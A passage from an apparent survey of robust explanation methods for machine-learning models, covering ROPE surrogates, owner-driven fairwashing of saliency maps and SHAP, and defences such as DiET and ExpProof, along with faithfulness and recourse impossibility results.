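Wicker and colleagues come closest to the size of change that attackers use, with a limit of 0.025 per pixel value, or 6.4 on the scale of 0 to 255. But they achieved this for small images and a network with only two convolutional layers. Their method does not handle pooling or batch normalisation, which standard image classifiers such as ResNets use. They also could not scale it to VGG16, an older deep network, because the ranges became too wide. More exact ways to calculate the ranges exist, but they need exponentially growing computation.

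A certificate for a small tabular network may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly and cover changes that matter. None of these methods has certified a map for a large image classifier against the perturbations used in the standard attacks, so the owner of such a classifier still has to rely on testing with the strongest attacks available.

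## Robust surrogate explanations for black-box models

Someone who can only query a model cannot retrain it to have smoother gradients or compute intervals through its layers. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) therefore applies robust optimisation to the explanation instead of the model. Its method, ROPE (RObust Post hoc Explanations), fits a surrogate, such as a logistic regression or a short set of rules, that imitates the black box. Unlike LIME's surrogates, which describe a model near a single input, this surrogate describes the model as a whole.

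People usually judge a surrogate by its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the black box. (The 2026 comparison used "fidelity" differently, to mean how little a defence had changed the maps.) Lakkaraju and colleagues object that a surrogate can have perfect fidelity on one set of data and still use the wrong features.

### Two features that move together

Suppose a bank's model approves applicants whose house value is at least average and ignores everything else. Income and house value are both spread evenly from −1 to 1, with an average of 0, and every past applicant's income equals her house value. The rule "approve if income is at least average" then matches the model's decision for every past applicant, and so does the rule "approve if income plus house value is at least 0". We therefore can't tell from the past data which rule the model uses.

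A shift that separates the features can make the income rule disagree with the model. If every income rises by 0.2 and every house value falls by 0.2, the income rule approves everyone who started at −0.2 or above, while the model approves only those who started at 0.2 or above. They now disagree on 20% of applicants.

ROPE looks for the surrogate g that best imitates the black box f under the worst shift of this kind:

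min over g of max over δ in Δ of E over x [ ℓ(g(x + δ), f(x + δ)) ]

The loss ℓ measures disagreement, and δ moves every input by the same amount. The set Δ contains every shift that satisfies

|δ₁| + … + |δₙ| ≤ s₀ and |δᵢ| ≤ δmax for every feature i

Lakkaraju and colleagues originally wanted to limit how many features shift, because people often use an explanation to predict the effect of changing a few features. The set of shifts that meet this limit is hard to optimise over, so they limited the total shift instead. If δmax is at most 1, Δ still includes all permitted shifts of up to s₀ features.

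The worst shift of the whole dataset can also be too hard to compute. ROPE therefore minimises an upper bound, in which each input has its own worst shift:

min over g of E over x [ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(g(x + δ), f(x + δ)) ]

This is adversarial training of the surrogate, with the black box supplying the correct answers. If each feature in the bank example can shift by up to 0.2, the rules disagree with the model on these shares of applicants:

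| Rule | Past data | Worst shift of the whole dataset | Worst shift for each applicant | Features become independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income ≥ 0 | 0% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Income + house value ≥ 0 | 0% | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| House value ≥ 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both objectives select the correct rule, although the upper bound overstates the error of the mixed rule. The last column shows the change that Lakkaraju and colleagues use to motivate their method. Δ does not contain this change, because moving all applicants by the same amount leaves their incomes and house values perfectly correlated.

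### Searching for the worst shift

For linear surrogates, ROPE approximates the loss around each input using its gradient. It then finds the worst shift by solving a linear program, which divides a total shift of s₀ among the features with the largest gradients in magnitude, up to δmax each. With a gradient of (3, −2, 0.5), s₀ = 1 and δmax = 0.6, the shift is (0.6, −0.4, 0). A gradient step then improves the surrogate at the shifted input.

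Part of that gradient depends on how the black box responds to the input. A model that returns only labels has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the search can respond only to features the surrogate already uses. This is enough to expose the income rule. But if the surrogate gives almost no weight to a feature the model relies on, the search will rarely shift that feature.

Rules have no gradient, so the second version of ROPE samples shifts from Δ. It counts a rule as wrong about an input if the black box gives a different answer after any of these shifts. The objective favours rule sets that cover many inputs with few errors, subject to a limit on the number of rules, and a local search finds an approximate solution.

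To make the search easier, Lakkaraju and colleagues use only the original input to check whether a rule applies. In the bank example, this shortcut prevents the method from distinguishing "income ≥ 0" from "house value ≥ 0". The two conditions cover exactly the same past applicants, and the model's outputs for those applicants after a shift do not depend on which rule is under test, so both rules get the same score. The penalty still discourages rules that cover people close to the model's decision boundary, which may help the surrogate in other ways.

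### From one state to another

The main experiments used three datasets, each with two natural subgroups:

- bail outcomes for about 31,000 defendants from courts in two US states
- school records for about 19,000 students from two districts, with on-time graduation as the outcome
- health records for about 22,000 patients from two Californian counties, with diabetes as the outcome

Lakkaraju and colleagues built each explanation on one subgroup and tested it on the other. The rivals were LIME, SHAP and MUSE, an earlier method that summarises a model as nested if-then rules. LIME and SHAP explain single predictions, so the researchers combined the explanations of a few representative inputs and applied the nearest one to each new input. ROPE came in single versions, with one surrogate for all the data, and clustered versions, with a separate surrogate for each group of similar inputs. These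 are the fidelities for a five-layer neural network, before and after the shift:

| Method | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, one rule set | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.69 |
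| ROPE, clustered logistic regressions | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.76 |
| ROPE, clustered rule sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

The clustered rule sets have the highest fidelity both before and after the shift on all three datasets. The same holds when the black box is a random forest, a set of boosted trees or a support vector machine. The single logistic regression loses the least fidelity, but its fidelity is low to begin with. On the school data it agrees with the network 57% of the time, while always giving the network's more common answer would agree at least 50% of the time.

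The experiments do not show how much of this is due to robust optimisation, because they omit the obvious control, the same clustered surrogates fitted without any shifts. Clustering alone raises ROPE's fidelity on the bail data by 18 points, so it may also account for part of ROPE's lead over the other methods. The paper also gives no values for s₀ and δmax, so readers cannot tell whether the move from one state to another resembled the shifts in Δ.

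Tests on synthetic data varied the shift directly. When the correlations between features changed, ROPE lost less than 10% of its fidelity and the other methods lost substantially more. When the features' averages changed, LIME and SHAP came closer to matching ROPE, which is odd because Δ describes this kind of shift. The labels in these datasets were random, so the networks had only noise to learn, and the results may not carry over to models that have learned real patterns.

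### Agreement and the features a model uses

The best evidence that ROPE finds the right features comes from tests in which the black box was itself a simple model. Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a logistic regression on one state's bail data, explained it using the other state's data, and measured the distance between its weights and the surrogate's. The distance was 2.69 for ROPE's single logistic regression, 4.28 for SHAP and 4.37 for LIME. When the black box was a rule set, ROPE's single rule set recovered an average of 6.23 of its rules, compared with 4.39 for MUSE.

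This is an advantage, but the test is easy. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) proposes that an explanation method should recover a black box exactly when the black box belongs to the surrogate's own family. ROPE did not recover the black box, though the distance between the weights may overstate its error. Doubling every weight of a logistic regression leaves its labels unchanged, so labels alone do not determine the scale of the weights.

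For other models, Lakkaraju and colleagues give a theorem that assumes the average worst-case error in the upper bound is at most ε. If one feature then changes by up to δmax, the resulting changes in the surrogate's output and the black box's output differ by at most 2ε on average. When ε is small, the surrogate's output must therefore depend on any feature that strongly affects the black box.

The experiments did not reach a small ε. On the bail network, the best surrogate disagreed with the model on 18% of the training data before any shift, so 2ε is at least 0.36. If changing a feature altered the model's decision for 10% of defendants, a surrogate could ignore that feature and still satisfy the theorem.

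Ordinary fidelity is even weaker evidence of which features a model uses, as Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed in *How do I fool you?*. They built a bail model that used race and gender, then searched for rules that imitated it without mentioning either. The rules agreed with the model on 98.2% of test cases, because other features carried much of the same information. Of the law students who saw the model itself, 9.1% would have trusted it enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of those who saw only the misleading rules. The study had 41 participants in four groups, so each percentage comes from about ten people, but the difference is very large.

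ROPE's objective could expose such a rule set. If Δ allows a shift that large, changing only a defendant's recorded race would alter some of the model's decisions but none of the rules' predictions. This helps a user who fits the surrogate herself, but an owner who supplies the explanation can still choose the misleading one. Lakkaraju and colleagues did not test ROPE against an attacker. They tested stability by adding random noise to the data and refitting the surrogate, which changed 18% to 21% less than the rival methods' explanations did.

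### Beyond the chosen shifts

A no-free-lunch theorem by Han and colleagues limits what any choice of Δ can achieve. However well a surrogate fits the model in one region, its largest error in some other region is at least as big as the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate of its kind could achieve over all inputs. For the function x² between −1 and 1, the line y = 0 fits almost perfectly near zero but is wrong by 1 at both ends. The line with the smallest worst-case error, y = ½, is still wrong by ½ at the ends and in the middle. Enlarging Δ protects the surrogate over a wider region but usually worsens its fit to the existing data.

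Even without a shift, a surrogate with high average fidelity can explain a model poorly for some people. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) audited surrogates on data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and the justice system. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below average. Such errors can conceal discrimination. If a model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and its surrogate approves 55% and 45%, the gap looks half as large as it is.

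Balagopalan and colleagues also tried robust training, with an adversary that changed the weight of each group instead of shifting the features. This reduced the differences in fidelity between groups but did not eliminate them, and the benefit depended on the dataset and the method. A surrogate can therefore be robust to one set of changes and still have poor fidelity for some groups.

High fidelity to a model also doesn't guarantee that a surrogate will predict real outcomes well. Eshbaugh (2025) found in *Faithful to What?* that surrogates could closely imitate a neural network yet miss what made it more accurate than simpler models. Some predicted real outcomes less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data.

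### Extensions up to 2026

Few methods closely resemble ROPE. Baniecki and Biecek note that most defences protect explanations of single predictions, and they cite ROPE as a rare defence for explanations of whole models. In *Accurate and Robust Feature Importance Estimation under Distribution Shifts*, Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2020) train a second network alongside the model to predict its errors, then score each feature by how much the predicted error rises when they hide it. This method needs neither a surrogate nor an adversary, but the second network reads the model's internal layers during training, so an outsider could not add it to a finished black box.

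Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, return to training the model. They found that a model's explanations can become unreliable on shifted data even when its predictions stay correct, so monitoring accuracy would not reveal the problem.

Other work applies the min-max idea to recourse, which is advice on what a rejected applicant should change to win approval. In *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), the adversary shifts the model instead of the data, since a bank may retrain its model before the applicant returns. In *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023), Bui, Nguyen and colleagues object that preparing for the worst model can make the advice unrealistically hard to follow. They instead build the safety margin into a linear surrogate by pushing its boundary towards the approved region.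 If the model approves incomes from $50,000, the surrogate's boundary might be $55,000. That is a sensible target for the applicant but an inaccurate description of the model, so a surrogate that is robust for recourse may be a poor explanation.

*Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) checks whether the surrogate matches the original network's predictions and also compares which edges of a graph matter most to each model. The two sets of edges overlap substantially, and the paper presents this as confirmation that the surrogate preserves the network's reasoning. The overlap is better evidence than matching predictions, but it depends on the method used to rank the edges.

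*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) tests fidelity by removing features and combines the result with a measure of robustness into a single Trust Score. One number makes explanation methods easy to compare, but readers can't tell from it whether a low score comes from instability or from crediting the wrong features.

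## When the model's owner is the manipulator

Most of the defences described so far work only if whoever trains the model wants its explanations to be honest. This suggests an argument against relying on robust training:

1. Robust training sets the model's parameters, so whoever trains the model has to carry it out.
2. When a company wants to hide what its model relies on, the company itself, or a supplier working for it, does the training.
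3. A company will not train its model to prevent a deception that it intends to commit.

Robust training can therefore protect explanations against outsiders but not against the owner.

The argument applies to RAR and its successors, the curvature penalties and R2ET, all of which change the model, but not to robust surrogates, which a user can fit without the owner's help. The argument also assumes that some owners have something to hide. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), a paper on visualising what neural networks respond to, describes a plausible motive. If a company discovers that its model exploits gender, removing the bias may reduce performance, so the company has a reason to hide it.

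Researchers have shown that this kind of deception is possible. The survey by Baniecki and Biecek describes models built to produce misleading saliency maps (Heo and colleagues, 2019) and to mislead LIME and SHAP (Slack and colleagues, 2020). In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) built image classifiers that produced false maps but differed from the originals in accuracy by only about 0.2%.

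### Outputs that accuracy does not test

Training and testing check a model's outputs on real inputs, but explanations also depend on its outputs for inputs that never occur. LIME and SHAP run the model on altered copies of an input, many of them unrealistic, and a gradient measures the effect of changing one pixel while the others stay the same.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so its gradient has 784 components. Suppose real digits close to a given image vary in only 20 independent ways, such as slant and thickness. The data determine the gradient in those 20 directions but do not constrain it in the other 764. Anders and colleagues proved that when data lie on a smooth surface with few dimensions, for any classifier there is another with identical outputs on all the data and a gradient map close to any chosen target. In this example, if the scores are scaled to lie between −½ and ½, the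 mean squared error between the map and its target is at most 20/784, or about 0.026.

The theorem concerns which models exist and does not show that training can find them, although training came close in the experiments. The theorem also suggests why gradient maps look noisy even when nobody has manipulated the model. According to Anders and colleagues, the gradient components that the data do not constrain are essentially random.

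### Asking only realistic questions

One response is to keep the explainer's queries close to real data. In the bank example from the previous section, every applicant's income equals her house value, so a model that uses only income makes the same decisions as one that uses only house value. SHAP with a fixed baseline can distinguish the two models, but only by querying them on hypothetical applicants whose income and house value differ. The owner can change the model's outputs for these applicants without changing any real decision.

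If SHAP instead fills in a missing house value with one that fits the applicant's income, it gives each feature half the credit in both models. The owner can then no longer alter the explanation by changing the model's outputs for impossible applicants. For the same reason, Lin and colleagues could prove tighter bounds for changed models when SHAP uses realistic values. However, the user can no longer tell which feature the model uses. If the two features were gender and a perfect proxy for it, a model that ignored gender would seem to use it, and a model that used only gender would seem to rely on it half as much as it did.

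Realistic values are also hard to calculate. They require estimates of the model's average output given the known features, as Sarpong and Commey point out. With 20 features, there are more than a million combinations of known features.

Baniecki and Biecek describe several practical versions of this defence. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues draw SHAP's replacement values from the neighbourhood of the input, while Blesch and colleagues use synthetic features that imitate the statistical relationships in the data. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja use data generators for both LIME and SHAP, and Shrotri and colleagues let the user rule out unrealistic queries in LIME. All four reduced or prevented the deception that Slack and colleagues had demonstrated, but an owner who knew how the auditor generated queries might design a different one.

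### Keeping the directions in which the data vary

Anders and colleagues apply the same idea to gradients. They split the gradient into a part along the directions in which the data vary and a part at right angles to them, and discard the second part. In the bank example, the data vary only along the direction (1, 1). The gradient is (1, 0) for the income model and (0, 1) for the house-value model, and projecting either onto that direction gives (½, ½). Two models that agree on all the data always have the same projected gradient, so in theory the owner can't change it without changing predictions on real data. The method has the same drawback as realistic queries, which is that the explanation no longer distinguishes between features that always move together.

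In practice, someone has to estimate the directions. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface to each image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. CIFAR-10 images are too far apart for this, so the team trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. They took the directions from how the reconstruction changes as those numbers change. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they expect that estimating the directions for ImageNet would be difficult and take a lot of computation.

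The projected maps of the manipulated networks looked very similar to those of the originals. Anders and colleagues also considered an owner who knows about the defence and trains the model to falsify the projected maps directly. On Fashion-MNIST, these maps were considerably harder to falsify than ordinary ones. This result matters because a real owner could read about the defence, but it comes from small greyscale images for which the directions are comparatively easy to estimate.

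### Looking for a double standard

An auditor can also check whether the model treats an explainer's queries differently from real inputs. Carmichael and Scheirer, whose work Baniecki and Biecek summarise, use nearest neighbours to score how unusual an input is for the label the model gives it. They compare the scores of real inputs with those of the explainer's queries. A large enough difference suggests manipulation, and removing the unusual queries partly restores the explanation. In one example, a model that predicted violent crime in US communities relied mainly on the share of white residents, but its disguised explanation ranked an irrelevant feature first. The defence moved the share of white residents back to first place.

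Another possible sign of a disguised model is that its LIME explanations change greatly when Shrotri and colleagues' constraints are applied. But a model built in good faith might also behave oddly on unrealistic inputs, because its training did not control its outputs there. Such signs therefore justify further investigation, but not an accusation.

Detection is much harder for a customer who sees only decisions and explanations. Baniecki and Biecek cite work by Merrer and Trédan on a remote service that explains its decisions using a different, fair-looking model. In Merrer and Trédan's experiments, users would have needed impractically many queries to detect the substitution.

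### Distilling the model

Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, retrain a copy of the model and explain the copy. They divide an image into a signal, the smallest set of pixels that predicts the label as well as the whole image, and a distractor, which carries no information about the label. In a picture of a camel, the sky might be the distractor. Painting the sky grey should not change the prediction, but it may, because the model has never seen such an image. An explanation method that works by erasing pixels would then wrongly mark the sky as important.

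Their method, Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET), makes the copy insensitive to such erasures. Let f₀ be the original model and f the copy. Each image x has a mask m, which at first keeps every pixel, and xₘ is the image after a uniform colour has replaced the pixels outside the mask. DiET alternates between two steps:

Mask step: minimise ‖m‖₁ + λ₁ · ‖f(x) − f(xₘ)‖₁

Model step: minimise ‖f(x) − f(xₘ)‖₁ + λ₂ · ‖f₀(x) − f(x)‖₁

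The mask step removes as many pixels as it can while keeping the copy's prediction roughly the same. The model step trains the copy to give the same prediction for the masked image as for the full one, and to keep its predictions close to the original model's. Between the steps, DiET rounds the mask so that it either keeps or drops each pixel. It drops more pixels in each round, and the final mask is the explanation.

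To test this on manipulated models, Bhalla and colleagues trained networks whose input gradients highlighted the top left corner of every image. They used two datasets for which they knew which pixels a correct explanation should highlight. One contained digits on cluttered backgrounds, and the other contained chest X-rays with a faint patch of noise on every healthy one. Ordinary networks relied entirely on this patch, and their accuracy fell from 100% to 0% when the patch appeared on the pneumonia images instead. For ordinary and manipulated networks, the table gives the overlap between each explanation and the correct pixels, divided by their union.

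| Method | Digits, ordinary | Digits, manipulated | X-rays, ordinary | X-rays, manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.454 | 0.821 | 0.631 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.004 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.040 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.158 | 0.045 | 0.000 |
| Input gradient | 0.117 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.000 |

The manipulation hardly affected DiET on the digits. On the X-rays, DiET lost almost a quarter of its score but still found most of the patch, while the other methods found practically nothing. However, the manipulation targeted input gradients, and the experiment did not include an owner who expected an auditor to use DiET.

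A more basic difficulty is that a disguised model and an honest one can agree on real images. The copies agreed with the manipulated networks on 97% to 100% of images, but this means only that DiET finds pixels that are enough to reproduce the decisions. The owner's model may use different ones. When two features carry the same information, the smallest mask has to include only one of them. Bhalla and colleagues prove that the method can recover the signal, but their theorem excludes such redundant data. Redundancy is common in lending, where postcode or income may partly stand in for a protected characteristic.

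### What the auditor must see

These replies require different kinds of access:

| Reply | From the owner | From an independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic queries | Answers to the auditor's queries | Real data, or a generator trained on them |
| Projected gradients | Gradients, or scores precise enough to estimate them | Enough data to show how inputs vary |
| Detection | Answers to realistic and unrealistic queries | A sample of real inputs |
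| DiET | A copy of the model | Images like those used in training |

Bhalla and colleagues list the need for full access to the model and its training data as a limitation of DiET, but the training data may not be essential. In a small test on ordinary digit networks, they tuned the copy on 1,500 unlabelled images from outside the training set. With 95% of the pixels masked, its accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 96.6% after tuning on the full training set.

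The independent source matters because an owner who supplies the data can influence what counts as realistic. None of these methods helps if the owner shows the auditor one model and uses another for customers.

### Proving that the calculation was honest

Cryptography can prevent that switch. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system that lets a bank keep its model secret while proving that it calculated an explanation correctly. The bank first publishes a commitment, a short string that reveals nothing about the model's weights but fits only those weights. For each application, it then returns a decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The applicant can use the proof to check that both the decision and the explanation came from the committed model, without learning anything else about the weights.

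LIME needs random samples, and a bank that could choose them might pick ones that gave an explanation that suited it. The bank therefore commits to a random number in advance, the applicant supplies another, and the sum of the two determines the samples. The proof also covers the model's prediction for each sample and the linear model that LIME fits to them.

Repeating the whole fit inside a proof would take too much computation, so ExpProof checks the result instead. For this kind of problem, a related calculation gives a lower limit on the error. If the bank's linear model has an error of 5.02 and the lower limit is 5.00, its error is at most 0.02 above the lowest possible, however the bank found the model.

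Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three financial datasets, using neural networks with two layers of 16 units and random forests of five or six trees. For the neural networks and standard LIME, a proof took up to about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. An applicant could easily check such a proof. But these networks are tiny, with well under a thousand weights, and a large model would require much more computation.

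They also tried a variant that explains the nearest point at which the decision changes. If an applicant is far from that point, all of LIME's samples may get the same decision, leaving nothing to explain. The variant was at least as faithful as LIME, but each proof took almost five minutes.

ExpProof prevents the owner from swapping models, adjusting LIME's settings for a particular applicant or inventing an explanation. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prevent the owner from committing to a model trained to mislead. The applicant would then get a valid proof of a false explanation. Yadav and colleagues suggest adding a zero-knowledge proof of training, which could show that the owner followed a stated procedure, though someone would still have to decide whether that procedure was acceptable.

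### Is there an honest explanation to prove?

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) make a more fundamental objection in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as debugging, from adversarial ones, where the explanation's provider and recipient have opposing interests. A bank that expects a rejected applicant to contest its decision wants an explanation that she can't use against it. Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank can find one without disguising its model, because a complicated model has no uniquely correct attribution and the bank can choose among many defensible ones.

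A model's owner can change a feature's SHAP score, without any error in the calculation, by choosing different reference data. Suppose a credit score adds points for income and subtracts 20 points from every woman. If SHAP compares a woman with a reference group that is half female, the average deduction in the group is 10 points, so her gender gets a score of −10. If the reference group contains only women, her gender gets a score of 0.

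The choice of model also affects the explanation. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues found that a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each. Other explanations state what change would have reversed a decision, such as a higher income. On the German Credit dataset, a common type of model allowed more than 100 such explanations for each person.

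Bordt and colleagues add that checking explanations is pointless once an examiner can query the model. She must query it to find out whether an explanation has anything to do with the decision, but she could use the same queries to test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates for men and women.

For a regulator looking for discrimination, this is a strong argument. A comparison of approval rates on real applications uses only the bank's actual decisions, so the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs can't distort it. But approval rates don't tell a rejected applicant why the bank turned her down, and she usually can't query the model hundreds of times. ExpProof at least lets her check that the bank did not make up its explanation.

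A regulator could also limit the bank's freedom by prescribing the explanation method, its settings and the reference data. Bordt and colleagues rightly reply that there is no principled way to make many of these choices, but a common rule can prevent opportunistic choices even if other rules would have been equally reasonable. A system like ExpProof could prove that the bank followed the rule. The bank would still choose the model, which the diabetes example suggests leaves it considerable freedom.

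Bordt and colleagues' position is also more compatible with the other replies than you would expect from their title. They accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation algorithms, as long as the examiner designs and runs them. An auditor could use realistic queries, projected gradients or DiET in this way. For those who don't want to leave the owner any discretion, they recommend banning black-box models in favour of models that people can interpret directly. However, they know of no research on how such models fare in adversarial settings.

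A draft of the EU's AI Act contained no general duty to explain decisions, but the version adopted in 2024 includes a right to explanation in Article 86. People seriously affected by certain decisions can ask for a clear account of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reported that an amending law had moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It is unclear whether this also delays Article 86, which is separate from those duties but depends on the high-risk classification. Under Article 86, the explanation comes from the organisation that made the disputed decision, and the applicant has no right to query the model or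 choose the explanation method.

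## Whether a stable explanation is a correct one

An applicant who asks for an explanation under Article 86 wants to know what counted against her. Even if the bank is honest and its explanation survives every attack, the explanation can still be wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to people. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers measure faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results.

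### Maps that never change

Many of the training penalties described so far compare a network's maps only with one another, so they would permit the network to give every image the same uninformative map. AAT penalises a low correlation between the clean and attacked maps, CRC penalises the angle between them, and the version of RAR in the 2026 comparison penalises the distance between them, so all three penalties are zero if the map never changes.

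The classification loss forces a network's outputs to differ between images, but the maps can still stay the same. In a ResNet20, every cell of the last layer can receive information from the whole 32×32-pixel image. So a network could in principle collect all its evidence in the top left cell and classify accurately, while Grad-CAM highlighted the top left corner of every image.

Comparing the defended network's maps with those of the original network guards against maps that are stable only because they are the same for every image. Suppose the original maps for two images are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the defended network gives (½, ½) for both. An attack cannot change the new maps, but their mean squared distance from the originals is 0.25, and no other constant map comes closer on average. X-PGD-AT and X-TRADES include a comparison with the original maps in their training losses, and the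 fidelity scores in the 2026 comparison apply the same check after training.

The comparison is limited because the original map describes the original network. If a defence trains the network to stop relying on a watermark, a correct map of the new network should no longer highlight the watermark. A penalty for departing from the original map would then make the explanation less faithful.

### Can a brittle explanation be correct?

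In the RAR paper, Chen and colleagues concede that a robust attribution is not necessarily correct, but maintain that "a model with brittle attribution can never be trusted". They regard attributions as facts about a model's behaviour, so they are criticising the model more than the explanation.

A correct explanation can change abruptly. Suppose a bank bases its decision on the higher of a couple's two incomes. Its score is max(x₁, x₂), whose gradient correctly jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1) when the second income overtakes the first. An explanation that stayed at (½, ½) would be stable but wrong on both sides of the jump. The bank's rule is easy to understand, and the jump in its gradient is no reason to distrust it.

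The defence is more convincing when an explanation changes much faster than the model's output. Infidelity measures how badly an explanation predicts the change in output when the input changes in some chosen way, and robust infidelity is the worst infidelity that a small perturbation of the input can produce. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proves that if the explanation is much more sensitive than the model, robust infidelity is at least the difference between the two sensitivities, so the explanation must be inaccurate for some nearby input.

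Whether the gradient gives the couple a correct answer depends on the size of the change they ask about. With incomes of 1.00 and 0.99, it correctly predicts the effect of losing 0.005 of the first income. For the loss of that whole income, it predicts that the score would fall by 1.00, but the score would fall by only 0.01. A brittle explanation can be correct about changes too small to make it flip, but people usually want to know about larger ones.

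*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) is more optimistic about stability, arguing that robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful ones, and that insights from different faithful interpretations should have common themes. However, Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Making each method more stable would not by itself bring them into agreement. Stability is better understood as one of several necessary tests of faithfulness, which is how *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) treats it.

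Evidence is mixed on whether stabilising explanations without changing the model makes them more faithful. When Gan and colleagues stabilised existing explanations with MeTFA, faithfulness fell slightly on some traditional metrics and rose considerably on robust metrics they had devised. They suggest that the unstabilised maps had scored well by overfitting to artefacts. That may be so, but the robust metrics are designed to reward stability, so the rise is weak evidence that more stable explanations are also more faithful.

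Chen and colleagues also suggest that RAR could help remove spurious correlations, since a model should not be able to attribute its predictions to them reliably. But some spurious features are very reliable. If a hospital stamps the same mark in the same corner of every scan of a sick patient, a network can rely on the mark and produce a stable map that highlights it. The map would be robust and faithful, and the fault would lie in the model.

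### Advice that has to change direction

Sometimes no stable explanation can be correct for the user's purpose. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves this for explanations meant to tell people how to get a better decision.

They suppose that a user with features x can move to any y within a distance δ, and is satisfied if the move brings a benefit of at least τ. For a credit score f, the benefit is f(y) − f(x). An attribution φ is recourse sensitive if, wherever a satisfactory y exists,

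φ(x) = α(y − x) for some α > 0 and some satisfactory y

The attribution must therefore point towards a change that would help, but its length doesn't matter. If several changes would help, it may point to any of them, and if none would, it may be anything. Robustness here means only that φ is continuous, which is a weaker requirement than the Lipschitz condition.

A loan scored on a single feature shows the conflict. Suppose a lender gives a loan of t years a score of 500 + (t − 10)², because short loans carry little risk and long ones earn more interest. An applicant can change the term by up to four years and needs at least eight more points.

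| Requested term | Best gain from a shorter loan | Best gain from a longer loan | Advice that would work | SmoothGrad | IG from a 10-year baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 32 | 0 | Shorter | −4 | 4 |
| 9 years | 24 | 8 | Either | −2 | 1 |
| 10 years | 16 | 16 | Either | 0 | 0 |
| 11 years | 8 | 24 | Either | 2 | 1 |
| 12 years | 0 | 32 | Longer | 4 | 4 |

Below nine years only a shorter loan helps, so the attribution must be negative. Above eleven years only a longer one helps, so it must be positive. A continuous attribution must therefore be zero somewhere between nine and eleven years. An applicant at that point would conclude that the term doesn't matter, although changing it in either direction would get her the points she needs. SmoothGrad fails in this way at ten years. IG also fails at eight years, where its positive score wrongly suggests that a longer loan would help.

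By the general theorem, for any such measure of benefit, under mild conditions, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous. The theorem does not establish this for every model, but Fokkema and colleagues expect it to hold for most non-trivial ones, because it takes only two neighbouring regions that partly overlap and require opposite advice.

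They also demonstrated the problem on pictures, with an example inspired by van Erven's attempts to get a new Dutch railway card. Their model accepts a portrait if the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and the background is large enough. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods and one version of LIME correctly indicated that the background should be darker relative to the person. For another, LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and IG all produced flat attribution maps, and following them would have left the contrast unchanged.

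Counterfactual explanations, which give the nearest input that would satisfy the user, provide recourse but are not continuous. In the loan example, an applicant whose term is just under ten years would be advised to shorten it by about 2.8 years, and one whose term is just over ten years to lengthen it by about the same amount. The advice jumps only at ten years, but a tiny change in the application could reverse it for anyone near that point.

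Fokkema and colleagues discuss several ways out:

- **Simpler models.** If a user only wants approval and the approved inputs form a convex set, the direction to the nearest approved input is both continuous and recourse sensitive. A lender that approved terms from 8 to 12 years would meet this condition, but one that approved terms below 6 or above 14 years would not.
- **Abstract features.** An explanation could use a transformed feature in which the model is linear. The loan score is linear in (t − 10)², so the lender could tell every applicant to move further away from ten years.
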